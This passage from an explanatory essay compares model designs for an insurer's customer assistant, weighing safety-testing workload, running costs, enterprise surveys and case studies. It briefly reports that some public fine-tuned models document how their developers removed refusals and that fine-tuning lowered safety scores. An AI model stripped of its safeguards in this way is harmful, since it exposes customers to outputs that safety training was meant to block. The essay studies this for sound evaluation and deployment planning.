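The insurer could instead download a model that somebody else has fine-tuned, but it may learn little about how that person tested it. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, collected 2,688 public models derived from four small base models. They kept the 1,298 whose descriptions contained words about training or safety. A judge model read these descriptions and found that only 147 documented any safety aims or measures. Even that number may overstate how many had safety testing, because a description could count if it explained how the developer had removed the model's refusals.

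Missing documentation doesn't prove that a model is unsafe. Han and Takahashi tested eight derivatives of Llama 3.2 1B, which on average scored 4.9 points lower on safety than Meta's safety-trained version. One of the eight was Meta's own model from before that training. Excluding that model, the average loss was about 3.1 points, and one of the remaining seven scored 6.2 points higher than the safety-trained version. A smaller set of Qwen models had no average loss of safety. The study's three judge models all gave the same label to only about 22% of answers, so differences of a few points are weak evidence.

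A simple patch may recover some of the loss. Han and Takahashi extracted a safety signal from the original model and added it to the fine-tuned ones without further training. This raised the safety of the Llama group by about 8.5 points. They don't claim that the patch withstands an attacker who knows about it. The buyer would also have to retest the patched model.

### Who pays for the testing

The developer of a general model can spread the cost of testing over thousands of customers. If the insurer fine-tunes that model, it can no longer rely fully on the developer's test results, because fine-tuning changes the model.

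The difference is large even when both products accept the same inputs. Suppose the assistant accepts text and photos in three languages, which makes nine combinations of language and input type. With a restricted general model, the insurer can again share the testing with the developer. It runs 300 tests per combination for its own three harm categories and 30 spot checks for the rest:

9 × 300 + 9 × 30 = 2,970 tests

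With a fine-tuned model, the buyer has to test all ten harm categories itself. A pairwise design needs 30 conditions, one for each pair of language and harm category, for a total of 9,000 tests. The fine-tuned model is supposed to be easier to test, but this buyer has to do about three times as much testing with it. Both products also need the language block tests.

Premise 6, that the red-teaming burden grows with the model's range, can thus be true for the developer and still mislead the buyer. The comparison would change if a vendor sold the insurer a specialised model with good test results for that exact model. It would also change if the general model's developer had published nothing useful about the insurer's languages or input types. The insurer would then have to test more harm categories in both designs.

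Lower running costs can justify the extra tests if the model is used enough. The tax-code paper estimates a cost of $4 to $5 per million tokens for a commercial model and about $0.04 for a small model on the company's own computers. If the insurer handles a million exchanges a year at 2,300 tokens each, it would pay roughly $9,200 to $11,500 for the commercial model and $92 for the small one. Paying people to write and grade the extra 6,030 tests could easily use up that saving of about $10,000. With a hundred million exchanges, the saving would be about $1 million, and the cost of testing would be small by comparison.

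These estimates probably favour the small model. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), by researchers at the chipmaker NVIDIA, argues for using more small models but acknowledges that cost comparisons often leave out the staff and infrastructure needed to run them. A shared general model can also keep its computers busier. The paper says the economics depend on the case and remain an open question.

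Premise 5, that every fix requires another round of tests, applies to all four designs, but the timing differs. When the developer of a general model releases a new version, the insurer has to retest its assistant or keep using the old version for as long as the developer offers it. An insurer with its own model can decide when to change it, but has to make its own repairs, and has to fine-tune and test again to benefit from a better base model. *Privacy Guard & Token Parsimony by Prompt and Context Handling* (2026) argues that in-house models are often impractical for general reasoning because new commercial models soon overtake them.

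### What companies choose

Forecasts and surveys differ on which models companies are choosing. Gartner (2025), which sells research and advice to companies, predicted in April 2025 that by 2027 organisations would use small task-specific models at least three times as much as general language models. It cited accuracy, speed and computing costs. In July, Gartner estimated that specialised models would account for $1.1 billion of the $14.2 billion spent on generative models that year, or about 8%. It also predicted that by 2027 more than half of the generative models used by enterprises would be specific to an industry or business function, up from 1% in 2024.

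Part of this predicted growth may depend on the definition of "specialised". In its April forecast, Gartner treats connecting a model to a company's documents as one way to create a specialised model. By that standard, a restricted general model that looks up the insurer's policies might count as specialised, although it needs no extra training.

The most detailed evidence on practice comes from Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams that had deployed or were piloting AI agents, and surveyed the builders of 86 such systems. Seventeen of the 20 teams used closed models, mostly the strongest available, and 14 did no fine-tuning or other training. Teams said that fine-tuning took a lot of work and that they had to repeat it when the underlying model changed.

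Among the exceptions, one team fine-tuned a model for maintaining computer infrastructure because it had a high volume of work and already owned the hardware. Others couldn't share sensitive data with an outside company. Of the four teams whose agents had to respond within a fixed time, three used fine-tuned models. Two teams built voice agents by chaining language models with speech software. The study's authors include employees of IBM, which sells AI models, and the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, and the research received gifts from several technology companies. The researchers also found some interviewees through their own contacts, so the percentages may not hold for companies in general.

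Investors' surveys show a similar preference for general models. Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026), in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, surveyed executives at 100 large companies for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. They report that large companies had moved away from fine-tuning towards writing better prompts and using different models for different tasks. Over a third preferred closed models because of data security, a shortage of AI staff and how fast these models were improving. Andreessen Horowitz invests in OpenAI, and the sample was not random.

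*2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (Tully, Das and colleagues, 2025), a Menlo Ventures survey of more than 150 technical leaders, found that spending was concentrating on a few high-performing closed models. A press release in the National Law Review, *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI*, summarises the reason as "performance dictates vendor choice". Menlo invests in Anthropic, which the survey named as the new market leader.

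Companies rarely settle on one model. In the Andreessen Horowitz survey, 81% used or were testing at least three families of models. Less than a year earlier, the share was 68%. In *How to scale AI in 2026*, IBM, which sells both models and the software to manage them, cites another survey in which 81% of organisations used three or more generative models. Each extra model needs its own tests, so these companies either accept the additional testing or don't test every model thoroughly.

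### Cases where a smaller model won

Cost is a common reason to choose a specialised model. *Multi-Model Synthetic Training for Mission-Critical Small Language Models* (2025) describes a small model for questions about shipping that cut annual costs from an estimated $2.19 million to $8,400. It answered 75% of questions correctly, which may be enough for an analyst who checks the answers but would be too low for an assistant that tells customers what their insurance policy covers.

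Some companies combine cheap and expensive models. According to *硅谷开始在大模型上“消费降级”了* (锦缎, 2026), a Chinese commentary on a Wall Street Journal report, the legal AI company Harvey gives routine work to GLM-5.2, a cheaper Chinese model that can call Anthropic's Fable 5 when a task is too hard. Harvey's president said the company wanted to cut costs substantially while keeping or improving performance. GLM-5.2 is a general model, so Harvey chose a cheaper model rather than a specialised one.

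Nambiar (2026), in *Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost*, tried a similar arrangement on a banking benchmark. Given the same instructions, different models were prone to different failures, so Nambiar adapted the instructions to each model and, in one version, sent difficult situations to a larger model. The reported saving excludes the developer's time and depends on a way to tell successful runs from failed ones, so it includes little of the insurer's cost of testing.

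In *Bigger AI models aren't always better* (Mills, 2026), Shane Eleniak, chief product officer of the broadband company Calix, argues for specialised models on grounds of accuracy and location. He compares a specialised model to a mechanic trained for one kind of repair. Calix can often diagnose a fault from data at a single customer's home, so a small model close to that data may suit it better than a large central one. Eleniak was speaking about his own company's technology.

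### Whether testing drives the choice

None of these surveys or cases shows a company choosing a specialised model because a general one would take too much red-teaming. The reasons companies give are cost, accuracy, speed, privacy, regulation and the effort of maintaining a model. Testing may still affect the choice, since the surveys may not have asked about it and companies may count it as part of cost or compliance.

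The closest evidence that safety is a reason for the choice comes from a 2024 survey. Willison (2024), quoting Menlo's report for that year, writes that 46% of organisations cited security and safety when they moved to a new language model, slightly more than the 44% who cited price. This suggests that buyers care about model safety. However, the figures do not measure how hard a model is to test, and these buyers may have moved from one general model to another.

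Interviews by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues show that testing problems affect how companies use a model. Seven of the 20 teams relied on expert reviewers because their tests didn't yet cover enough. In five cases, agents made more errors on more complex tasks, especially when combining different kinds of data, so the team often had people check the results. One team could not use standard benchmarks because each client had its own tools and local forms of dialogue. Another kept older models running because newer ones could break its agents. The teams mostly responded by limiting what their agents could do and adding human checks, which is closer to using a restricted general model than a specialised one.

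### When each design is the better choice

The insurer can compare the designs by running the same few hundred tests on each before it commits to one. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) recommends testing a model inside the application, with the settings the company will use, and counting the cost of measurement, since judge models can be expensive. Falling prices also make it risky to choose a design for cost alone. Mills (2026) reported in September, in *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier*, that AI companies have begun to compete on cost. A saving that justifies fine-tuning this year may therefore be much smaller next year.

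An open general model is the better choice when customers use many languages and input types and combine them in ways that a chain of specialised models would handle badly. For example, a customer might circle a dent in a photo and ask aloud, "Is this one covered too?" The insurer has to be willing to test that full range and to keep testing when the developer updates the model.

If most customers communicate by text or photo in one of three languages, a restricted general model is usually the better starting point. It keeps the developer's safety training and reduces testing nearly as much as a specialised model would. The insurer must be able to offer its other customers a human agent, and it can add another language or input type later, after testing it.

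A chain suits products in which the words carry nearly all the meaning and staff need a written record of what the model received. It is also useful if the insurer expects to replace one part often. It is a poor choice where the transcriber struggles with the customers' language or background noise, or where the assistant has to react to a caller's distress.

A fine-tuned small model is best for high-volume tasks with a fixed set of answers, such as sorting claims or extracting policy numbers. It can also be the right choice for conversation if data must stay inside the company, replies must be very fast, or general models have proved inaccurate in the insurer's own tests. The insurer then needs people who can test the model for every kind of harm, repair it and retrain it.
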